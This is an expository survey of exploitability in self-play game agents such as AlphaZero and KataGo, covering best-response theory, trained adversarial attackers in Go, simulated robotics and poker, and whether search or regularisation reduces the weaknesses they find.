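# Exploitability of learned search and planning policies, and whether diversity, entropy and KL regularisation reduce it

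## What it means for a planning policy to be exploitable

In game theory, the exploitability of a player's policy, the rule it uses to pick moves, measures how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. Computer poker researchers have long used it to judge their programs. It now matters for programs that learn a game by playing against themselves and choose each move by searching ahead, because some of these play far above human level and still lose to opponents that play badly. In the best-known case, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, but lost to human amateurs.

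Proposed remedies include training against a varied population of opponents, rewarding the policy for randomness (entropy regularisation), and penalising it for deviating from a reference policy (KL regularisation). Any of these might make a program stronger on average without reducing its worst losses, or the reverse, so we need definitions that distinguish average strength from worst-case losses.

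### Value, best response and equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Go and chess are examples if a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability that player $i$ takes each action in each situation the player can face. A pair of policies determines the players' expected payoffs, $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ and $u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)=-u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$.

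Suppose player 1 has to announce a policy and the opponent then picks the most damaging reply. The most that player 1 can secure on these terms is the value of the game:

$$v_1=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

The number is the same if player 2 announces first, so the value is unique, and player 2's value is $v_2=-v_1$. A best response to a fixed policy $\pi$, written $b(\pi)$, is a policy that earns the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone. *Student of Games* (2021) notes that equilibria in this class of games are also interchangeable, so player 1's half of one equilibrium still forms an equilibrium with player 2's half of another. A player can therefore compute an equilibrium policy without guessing which one the opponent has chosen, and will earn at least the value of the game,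 on average, against any opponent. This guarantee is much weaker in games with three or more players.

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define the exploitability of a single policy as its shortfall from that guarantee:

$$\varepsilon_i(\pi_i)=v_i-u_i(\pi_i,b(\pi_i))$$

The number is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy secures the value of the game.

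NashConv applies to a pair of policies. It adds up what each player would gain by switching to a best response while the other stands still:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_i\big[u_i(b(\pi_{-i}),\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ is the other player's policy. In a zero-sum game the two subtracted terms cancel, and what remains equals $\varepsilon_1(\pi_1)+\varepsilon_2(\pi_2)$. This is handy, because nobody knows the value of most large games and NashConv does not need it.

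Papers define "exploitability" differently. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) define it as NashConv divided by the number of players. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) uses the word for NashConv itself. The same pair of policies can therefore score 0.25 in one paper and 0.5 in another. Studies of Go mostly report an attacker's win rate instead. If there are no draws, an attacker that wins a fraction $w$ of its games earns an average of $2w-1$ per game, so a 50% win rate is break-even.

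### Rock-paper-scissors, and why averages mislead

If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half of the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors, and so averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a game. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors −0.25. No mixture does better than always playing paper, so paper is a best response. The policy averages −0.25 against it, so its exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25, the game's value minus that average. If both players use the 50/25/25 policy, NashConv is 0.5. A policy that plays each option a third of the time has exploitability zero.

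Suppose the 50/25/25 policy plays a tournament against ten opponents, nine of whom always play scissors and one of whom always plays paper. It wins an average of 0.25 a game against each of the nine and loses an average of 0.25 a game to the tenth, so its overall average is 0.2. The unexploitable policy scores lower, averaging 0 against the same opponents.

Johanson and colleagues computed the exact exploitability of seven entries in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The entries played heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Exploitability was measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. On that scale, a strong professional aims to win 50, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. PULPO, which won the event for total winnings against the field, was exploitable for 399. Its designers gave up worst-case safety for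 better results against weak opponents. Rockhopper, the top-ranked agent in the head-to-head results, was exploitable for 300. The least exploitable entry, at 135, did no better than roughly break even against Rockhopper.

Ranking players by average results also assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a game as transitive if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, since rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Elo, the usual rating system in chess, gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers, so Elo ratings cannot represent such a cycle.

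*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) treats real games as having both a transitive and a non-transitive component and argues, in Wang and colleagues' summary, that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. Wang and colleagues' own result is an exception at a high level of skill: KataGo beats professionals, the trained attacker beats KataGo, and most amateurs beat the attacker. They look for a cycle of this kind before calling something an exploit, since a new player that beat KataGo and everyone else would just be better at Go.

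### How an AlphaZero-style agent learns and moves

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced DeepMind's program AlphaZero, and KataGo follows its design with many refinements. The learned part is a neural network that takes a position $s$ and outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimate $v$ of the expected result. The network can play by itself, but AlphaZero normally uses it to guide a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of likely continuations from the current position.

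The tree grows one simulation at a time. Each simulation walks down from the current position, and at every step it takes the move $a$ with the highest

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, and $P$ is the network's probability for it. $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ are the number of times the search has passed through the position and the move, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for moves with a high probability and few visits, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. When the search reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search averages that evaluation into the $Q$ of every move along the path. After a set number of simulations (800 a move in AlphaZero's training), the program plays the most visited move or, when training calls for variety,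 picks a move with probability proportional to its visits. The number of visits per move is the usual measure of search effort.

Training needs no human games. In self-play the program takes both sides, and for each position of a finished game it stores the search's visit proportions $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the final result $z$. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower

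$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the value estimate toward the actual result, the second shifts the move probabilities toward the search's choices, and the third keeps the weights small. The updated network guides the search in the next games. AlphaZero's Go version played 21 million games this way. The chess version later played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and lost none. That is strong evidence about play against Stockfish, but it does not limit how much a best response could win against AlphaZero.

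Self-play does not always remove exploitable errors, even though each side profits from the other's mistakes. Idealised versions provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, claims convergence for zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, and warns of cycling elsewhere. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) traces the cycling to an assumption of transitivity, namely that a version which beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that keeps learning to beat its last version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and every version loses a full point per game to the right reply.

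In Go, the problem is more one of coverage. AlphaZero's training games all start from the empty board. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, point out that the program samples its moves at random only over the first few turns and then plays the most visited move, so noise in the search is the only remaining source of variety. More randomness would widen the coverage, but the network would then learn from weaker play, so designers keep it low. Two copies of a strong player also avoid whatever both evaluate as bad, whereas an attacker can play moves that no strong player would choose and reach positions on which the network has hardly been trained. Wang and colleagues add that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and makes the agent resistant to them, so those that remain are hard to find by ordinary play.

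Search corrects some of the network's errors. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging evaluations over a large subtree lets these errors cancel out. This is plausible when the errors are scattered, but if the network misjudges a whole family of positions in the same direction, the average will be wrong in that direction too.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* that a program can stop improving under self-play while correctable errors remain. They trained a nearly converged model for 9×9 Go for 40 more iterations. Starting games from the empty board or from uniformly chosen past positions brought no improvement, but starting from positions that the program had badly misjudged raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%. This is a gain in average strength against one conventional opponent, so it doesn't establish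 whether worst-case loss also fell. Varied starting positions are also not enough to prevent exploitation, since KataGo's own training method includes them.

### Exact best responses and lower bounds

For a small game a computer can find an exact best response by working backwards from the ends of the game. Call the agent under test the victim and the opponent built to beat it the attacker (many papers write "adversary"). The procedure, with the victim's policy fixed, is:

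1. At every final position, record the attacker's payoff.
2. Where the victim is to move, average the values of the next positions, weighted by the victim's move probabilities.
3. Where the attacker is to move, take the largest of the next values and record the move that leads to it.

The value computed for the starting position is the most any attacker can earn on average, and the recorded moves are a best response.

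A two-move game illustrates how exploitability is calculated. The attacker opens left or right, the victim replies, and the winner scores 1 and the loser −1. A correct reply to either opening wins for the victim, so the game's value to the victim is 1. The victim replies correctly to left 90% of the time, which gives the attacker an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. It replies correctly to right only 30% of the time, which gives the attacker 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The attacker therefore chooses right, the victim's expected score is −0.4, and its exploitability is 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4. If the victim's own copies nearly always opened left during self-play training, the victim had few chances to learn the correct reply to right.

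Hidden cards complicate the calculation because the attacker must track the probability that the opponent holds each possible hand, and must choose a single action for all the situations it cannot tell apart. But the main obstacle is the game's size, because the procedure visits every state. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10<sup>17</sup> states, and at three billion states a second one pass would take ten years. Johanson and colleagues reused calculations across hands, merged equivalent suits and split the work into 24,570 independent pieces, which cut the time to about a day on 72 processors.

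No shortcut of that kind makes the calculation feasible for Go. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) gives the game roughly 10<sup>170</sup> decision points. Processing three billion a second would take about 10<sup>153</sup> years, not counting the search that the victim runs at each of its turns. Even chess, which has 10<sup>47</sup> positions according to *Learning to Play* (2026), would take about 10<sup>30</sup> years at the same rate.

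So researchers train an attacker instead. Once they freeze the victim's policy, the victim is just part of the attacker's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can look for a policy that earns as much as possible in it. Whatever attacker $\alpha$ comes out of the training,

$$u(\alpha,\pi)\le u(b(\pi),\pi)$$

where $u$ is the attacker's payoff and $\pi$ the victim's policy, because a best response earns the maximum by definition. The attacker's winnings above its value of the game are therefore a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. An attacker that wins proves a weakness of at least that size. An attacker that loses proves very little, since the victim may be sound or the attacker may be poor. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a common practice: train an opponent against the frozen policy until it converges, and report its success rate as the estimated exploitability.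 Convergence there means only that this particular attacker has stopped improving.

The gap between the lower bound and the true exploitability varies widely. Timbers and colleagues checked their method in seven small games where they could also compute the exact answer, and against approximate equilibrium policies their attackers earned between 94.9% and 99.9% of what a true best response would. No such check is possible in Go. Their first attackers there won roughly 20% of games against one AlphaZero-type agent and 40% against another. Both rates are below break-even if the players alternate colours, so they don't demonstrate exploitability on their own. When they changed the training schedule so that the attacker faced victims with gradually more search, the estimated win rate rose to around 90%. (Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against a victim without search and 65%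 against one with 800 visits.)

Results in poker are just as uneven. Local best response, an older attack that relies on hand-written poker knowledge, won between 496 and 3,763 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the same policy, depending on which bet sizes the experimenters let it consider.

Lower bounds on the exploitability of two agents cannot establish which is less exploitable. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the Go agent that gave up 20% was less exploitable than the one that gave up 40%, although it was the weaker player and had won only 23.25% of its games against the other. They may well be right, but the two bounds don't prove it. Tests of defences call for the same caution. If a defended program beats an attacker trained against its undefended version, the defence may only have made that attacker out of date. An adaptive attack, in which researchers train the attacker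 against the defended program itself, is more informative, but how much a failed attack shows still depends on the effort they put into it.

### Entropy, KL divergence and GFlowNets

The entropy of a policy in a given situation, $H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. It is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest, at $\log n$, when the policy chooses evenly among $n$ actions. Entropy regularisation adds $\tau H(\pi)$ to the payoff during training, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly randomness is rewarded.

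The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$, measures how far a policy $\pi$ departs from a reference policy $\rho$, which some papers call the magnet or anchor. It is zero only when the two policies are the same, and it is large when $\pi$ often takes actions that $\rho$ almost never takes. A KL constraint penalises or caps this departure. If the reference is uniform over $n$ actions, then $D=\log n-H$, where $H$ is the entropy of $\pi$, so the penalty is equivalent to entropy regularisation.

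In rock-paper-scissors, the 50/25/25 policy has an entropy of 1.04 nats, and the maximum is 1.10. Raising its entropy toward the maximum makes it less exploitable, because the equilibrium of that game happens to be uniform. In a Go position with only one saving move, raising the policy's entropy makes it blunder more often.

To produce varied outcomes, a generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns a policy that reaches each possible outcome with probability proportional to its reward.

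## Trained attackers against strong agents

### First attacks, on simulated robots

The attacks on Go programs grew out of earlier work with simulated robots. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, took agents that other researchers had trained by self-play to wrestle, take penalty kicks and run past a blocker. They froze these agents and trained opponents to beat them. Most earlier attacks on learned agents had changed the agent's input directly, for example by adding noise to an image. A real opponent can rarely do that. A pedestrian, for example, can step in front of a self-driving car but can't edit what its camera records. Gleave and colleagues therefore let the attacker influence the frozen agent only by moving its own body.

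The attacker sees the victim's actions but not its network weights. Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave it a reward only at the end of each bout, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims.

The clearest result came from a game in which a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker. The trained attacker, playing the blocker, never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of its games, while the normal blocker, trained by self-play, won 47%. If there are no draws, switching to the attacker raises the blocker's average payoff from −0.06 to 0.72, so the NashConv of the original pair is at least 0.78. (The two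 roles differ and nobody knows the value of this game, so the 86% does not give the runner's own exploitability.)

The attacks worked better in some cases than in others. In humanoid sumo a player that falls over loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the attacker. Against two other victims the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary self-play opponents did, so those opponents gave a better lower bound on the two victims' exploitability.

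To find out how the attacker was winning, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, replacing it with a fixed reading from a typical start, and replayed the games. As expected, the blind runner did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the attacker, however, the blind runner won 99% of the time. The attacker had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Strange behaviour alone does not have this effect, since a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of their games.

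A second experiment compared humanoid sumo with sumo between four-legged "ants". The attacker won far less often in the ant version, where its joint positions make up 15 of the victim's inputs, compared with 24 in the humanoid version. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that a victim is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of its input. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

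Gleave and colleagues also trained the runner further against its attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. They then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had originally. The new attackers won differently, by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues saw this physical way of stopping the runner as a sign that repeated rounds of this training might eventually remove the stranger failures.

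### Learning a best response with search

The robots reacted to each moment without looking ahead. Programs for Go and chess search, and it was reasonable to expect that search would catch this sort of mistake. Timbers and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability*, gave the attacker a search of its own. Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR (information-set Monte Carlo tree search best response), also handles games with hidden cards. It chooses a move as follows:

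1. List the hands the victim might hold. Use Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each, given how the victim's policy would have acted with it so far, and draw one at random.
2. Walk down the search tree from the current position. At the attacker's turns, pick moves by a rule like AlphaZero's. At the victim's turns, draw the move from the victim's own policy.
3. On reaching a new position, take the attacker network's estimate of its value, or the true payoff if the game is over, and update the averages along the path.
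4. Repeat for a set number of simulations, then choose a move according to the visit counts.

The attacker's network then trains on the visit proportions and final results, as AlphaZero's does. The important change is in step 2, where the search uses the replies the victim would really make, including the bad ones. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find good replies, so it rejects any plan that a good reply would refute. Step 1 matters in poker because older versions of information-set search did not draw hands from the correct distribution, and so would not reach an exact best response even with unlimited time. Go and chess have no hidden information, so step 1 is unnecessary.

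The table shows the attackers' winnings as a percentage of what a true best response would win. The second column is for victims that move at random, and the third is for victims whose policies were computed to be close to equilibrium. For chess, Go and the full game of Scotland Yard (a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive), the percentages are based on the assumption that a perfect attacker would beat a random player every time.

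| Game | Random victim | Near-equilibrium victim |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker (a very small poker game) | 98% | – |
| Goofspiel with 4, 5 and 6 cards | 97%, 95%, 97% | 99.9%, 95.7%, 99.5% |
| Scotland Yard, four small maps | 96–99% | 94.9–99.9% |
| Scotland Yard, full game | 99% | – |
| Limit hold'em | 90% | – |
| Connect Four | 100% | – |
| Chess | 90% | – |
| Go | 100% | – |

These are good scores, but most of the victims are easy ones, and the harder victims all come from small games. A test against a strong poker program gives a less comfortable picture. Slumbot plays no-limit hold'em, in which players choose their own bet sizes. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from it, well above the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand. Yet local best response had already won as much as 4,020 from Slumbot when its designers made it check or call through the first two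 betting rounds. The learned attacker therefore found less than a third of a known weakness. (The two figures may not describe exactly the same policy, since Timbers and colleagues had to reconstruct Slumbot from its author's files.)

Timbers and colleagues also suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs. In Leduc poker they compared a player that always folds with one produced by seven rounds of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. The two are almost equally exploitable, at 1.00 and 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to beat the second. Someone deciding whether to deploy a program may want to know how hard a best response is to find, as well as how much it would win.

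A 2020 version of *Approximate Exploitability* reports chess and Go experiments that went wrong in instructive ways. In chess, the attacker beat an AlphaZero-type agent saved after 50,000 training steps, but failed against versions saved at 100,000 steps or later. Those later versions were not especially strong. With search, the agent could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but no higher. Timbers and colleagues think the attack failed because the attacker started from random weights and never won a game, so it had nothing to learn from. If so, the failure is almost no evidence that the later versions were hard to exploit.

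In Go, the attacker won no matter how many simulations the victim used, although more simulations made the exploit slower to find. The attacker avoided passing until the board was nearly full. When both players then passed, the automatic scoring counted stones that human players would have removed as dead, which put the attacker ahead. The victim's network gave passing a very low probability, so the search rarely explored it until the end of the game, when the network evaluated the result as a certain win. In one game the search eventually lowered that estimate to a 23% chance of winning, but the victim passed anyway because it plays the most visited move, and passing already had the most visits.

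For the 2022 results, Timbers and colleagues trained the attacker against victims that used 1, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 simulations. This schedule addresses the problem that made the chess attacker fail, because an attacker that can already beat a weak victim has some wins to learn from when it plays a slightly stronger one.

### Victim-play against KataGo

Wang and colleagues, working at the same time as Timbers and colleagues, combined the approach of Gleave and colleagues with AlphaZero-style training. They attacked KataGo, whose developers publish its whole training history. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't inspect the weights. During games, it can only place stones or pass.

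In the training method, called victim-play, the attacker plays against a frozen victim, KataGo, instead of itself. It learns only from its own turns, since copying KataGo's moves would only teach it to play like KataGo. Its search, adversarial MCTS, works much like ISMCTS-BR in a game without hidden information. On its own turns, the attacker follows AlphaZero's selection rule, except that the average evaluations and visit counts exclude non-terminal positions where the victim is to move. On the victim's turns, the search samples a move from KataGo's network.

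This basic version models KataGo as playing without search, which saves compute but is inaccurate for most of the matches, where KataGo does search. A recursive version runs KataGo's own search at every victim turn. It predicts the victim much better, but it multiplies the compute by the number of visits the victim uses. With 600 attacker visits and 4,096 victim visits, a single move could take up to 2.5 million visits, so the main experiments use the basic version.

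The attacker's network is much smaller than the victim's, with 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40, and it starts from random weights. On its own it would lose every game to the finished KataGo. KataGo's training method helps by including extra prediction tasks, such as which player will end up owning each point on the board, which the attacker can learn from even in lost games. The attacker also trains against a series of victims, starting with old, weak versions of KataGo and moving on to the strongest version without search. In the longer of the two training runs, it then faces the strongest version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits a move. It moves to the next victim when its win rate against the current one passes 50%, or 75% in the later stages.

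### The pass attack

The first attacker trained this way won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. That network is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker secures one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones, which a human player would call dead, in the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo then passes, and the attacker ends the game by passing too. Under the computer rules used, an area scores only if it contains no enemy stones, so the attacker scores its corner and KataGo gets nothing for most of its own territory.

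In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that players normally remove dead stones before they count, and that by this standard the attacker loses. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo trained under the rules they used, and that they had switched off the features that make it play more like a human. They also examined KataGo's predictions in 250 games, 247 of which it passed and lost. After its final move, its network put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by 135 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. Lan and colleagues are right that the attack would not impress a Go player. But exploitability is a property of a policy in a particular game, and under the rules KataGo had trained on, it made a real error and lost nearly every time.

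The error was also easy to correct with a little search. When KataGo searched 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, and at 32 or more visits it never won. With the recursive version of its search, the attacker won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Even cruder opponents had similar success against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training. Without search, that network lost every game to a program that placed stones at random, but four visits per move made it much harder to beat.

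### The cyclic attack

To remove this weakness, Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The pass attacker then lost all 1,000 games against this version. They trained a second attacker from scratch against the same version, and it found a more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The second attacker first builds a small group and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of connected stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside. For many moves KataGo could save the ring, often easily, and a human player would see the danger, but KataGo plays elsewhere. The attacker then captures the whole ring and wins. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

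Search does not remove this error. The table shows results against KataGo without the added rule about passing.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Cyclic attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With the rule switched on, the attacker won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, so its success does not depend on odd behaviour caused by the rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 128 visits and much stronger than any human at 4,096. If the players alternate colours, a 97.3% win rate averages 0.95 points a game. The maximum is 1, so the lower bound at this setting is close to the worst possible result. The last two rows are based on 50 games each and have a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way.

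This attack took far more compute than the first, using 2,223 processor-days, or 14.0% of the compute used to train KataGo. A version of the attacker saved earlier in the run, at 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (with the passing rule on). Most of the compute went to the victim, which had to search at every one of its turns. The attacker had played about 1 million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

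To check that the attacker was not simply better at Go, Wang and colleagues tested it against people. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points with black and 65.5 with white. They then ran it publicly for a month on KGS, an online Go server. After more than 2,300 games it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The attacker was at some disadvantage because its search modelled human opponents as KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have changed much, given how poorly their attackers did even against other versions of KataGo. An attacker trained against the final network did worse against an older, weaker one, and vice versa, so different stages of training seem to have somewhat different weaknesses.

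### Transfer to other programs and to human players

Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic attacker only against KataGo, then tested it without further training against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are far below 50%, so they do not prove that either program is exploitable. They are still surprising, because the best humans almost never beat these programs, while the attacker plays at a beginner's level and its search was predicting KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

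Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then carried out the same plan without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on KGS, a KataGo version run by someone outside the team. He also beat that bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they were running at 100,000 visits a move. Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

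This rules out a memorised sequence of moves, or a pattern of stones that happened to cause errors in one network, as the explanation for the computer attacker's success, because neither would work against a different program. A person can describe the plan in a few sentences and adjust it to whatever the opponent does. The same misjudgement of rings must exist in several independently trained programs, although these experiments do not show which part of their shared design produces it.

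Wang and colleagues found where the weakness shows up inside KataGo. They compared the network's internal activity on two positions, one with a ring and one that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. The activity looked similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels in the 26th behaved very differently.

### How far more search helps

The fall in the attacker's win rates in the table suggests that search protects KataGo to some extent. However, the attacker's search assumes a victim that does not look ahead, and this assumption becomes less accurate as the victim searches more. The attacker may therefore be losing because it predicts the victim's moves badly, while the victim's judgement stays as poor as before.

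To separate the two, Pelrine picked ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move, and found the last position in each that it could still have won. KataGo then searched these positions again with more visits. No attacker was involved, so an attacker's predictions could not affect the result. More search improved KataGo's judgement. At 500,000 visits it preferred a winning move in eight of the ten positions, a losing move in one, and a move that left the outcome undecided in the other.

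But those losses came against an attacker that had trained against victims with no more than 256 visits. The final attacker had trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits, and its traps are deeper. In a sample of 25 wins by each, the earlier attacker captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it, while the final attacker, playing against 10 million visits, captured it 8.4 moves after. The two-move difference matters because each extra move multiplies the number of continuations a search has to consider. When Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and let it search each for 1 billion, it still chose a losing move in all five.

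Averaging the network's evaluations does not help when they are all wrong in the same direction. If the network evaluates a threatened ring as safe, the search has little evidence of the danger until a line of play reaches the capture or comes close to it. Extra visits help mainly by extending the lines that far.

The attacker also models its victim inaccurately, so its win rates at high visit counts are probably lower than a better-informed attacker would achieve. In a test with the earlier attacker, the recursive search won every game, including games at settings where the basic search lost some. The final attacker lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. When Wang and colleagues replayed those five positions with a recursive search, it found the right move in every one, sometimes with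 as few as 10 simulated victim visits. Giving the attacker more visits did not help. It did best with between 128 and 600, so it was limited by its knowledge of the victim rather than by how far it looked ahead.

Adding search is not a reliable fix in practice. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and it still lost about 70% of its games to the attacker. KataGo's developer has since retrained the program on ring positions, but in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) a newly trained ring attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version playing at 65,536 visits.

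### Changing the position instead of playing

All of these attackers have to reach the position they want through legal play. Lan and colleagues dropped that requirement and looked for positions in which a Go program makes an obvious mistake, however the position came about. They start from a position $s$ in a real game and add either one stone or one stone of each colour, producing a new position $s'$. The added stones must make no difference. A strong program with 800 simulations acts as examiner and estimates the winning chances $V$, and the change counts only if

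$$|V(s)-V(s')|\le\eta$$

for a small threshold $\eta$. Each added stone must also be worth no more than a pass, and in Go the search considers only stones placed inside territory that already belongs to one side, so that a human can see they are irrelevant. The attack succeeds if the victim plays a good move in $s$ and a much worse one in $s'$.

The examiner can make the same mistake as the victim, since both rely on the same kind of network. Lan and colleagues therefore require the examiner to evaluate the move that was best in the original position, so that it will detect whether that move is still good.

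They tested four public programs on six sets of games. With two added stones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks playing without search. Against KataGo with 50 simulations a move, it found a losing mistake in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games they tried. Amateur players who looked at the examples agreed in 90% of cases that the program's move was clearly inferior. In one example, KataGo was about to capture a large white group. After two irrelevant stones were added, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the white group live. Its network had given the capturing move such a low probability that 50 simulations did not reveal the move's value.

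Wang and colleagues point out that this gives the attacker a lot of power. When one of the added stones belongs to the victim, the attacker has in effect chosen a move for it, and anyone who could do that in a real game could make the victim resign. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, and the altered history includes a pointless stone that KataGo appears to have just played, which it would not normally do. The 58% is therefore not a win rate and puts no lower bound on exploitability. Lan and colleagues also used far less search than is usual in a serious match, and more simulations generally made their attack harder.

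Lan and colleagues found elementary mistakes one or two stones away from positions that arise when strong programs play each other. The ring attack leaves open the possibility that KataGo is reliable except when an attacker works to create that rare shape. Errors this close to normal play are hard to attribute to a single unfamiliar shape, although an opponent may have no way of steering a game into most of these positions.

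### A best-response test in Liar's Poker

The Go experiments date from 2020 to 2024. A more recent test targeted an agent that does not search and whose training included regularisation. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained an agent called Solly to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Each player holds a few hidden digits, and players take turns either raising a bid on how often a digit appears across all hands or challenging the last bid. In the smallest version, each player has three digits between 1 and 3. Solly learned by regularised Nash dynamics, a form of self-play that adds a regularisation term to the reward.

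The attackers in this test were more limited than those in Go. They could play against a frozen Solly as often as training allowed, but they could not consult its network during a game or search. Dewey and colleagues trained them by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the payoff of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted payoff. Each attacker trained for 1 million steps and specialised in one seat at the table.

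In the two-player game, the attackers won an average of 0.12 units a hand from Solly over 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 0.03. Each hand wins or loses one unit, so Solly won 44% of hands. It won 48% of 100 hands against experienced human players, too small a sample to distinguish from an even match. Against OpenAI's language models, it won 60% of hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3. The matches against humans and language models would not have revealed a reliable way to beat Solly. Solly lost less heavily than KataGo, but luck decides many hands of Liar's Poker, so even a perfect attacker could not win 97% of them.

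In the three-player game, one attacker played against two copies of Solly. It earned about 1 unit a round against a version from early in training and about 0.25 against later versions. A player who won every round on its own bid would earn 2. Self-play made Solly harder to exploit by this method. Equilibrium guarantees are much weaker with three players, so the 0.25 is what this attacker earned and doesn't measure how far Solly was from a guaranteed result.

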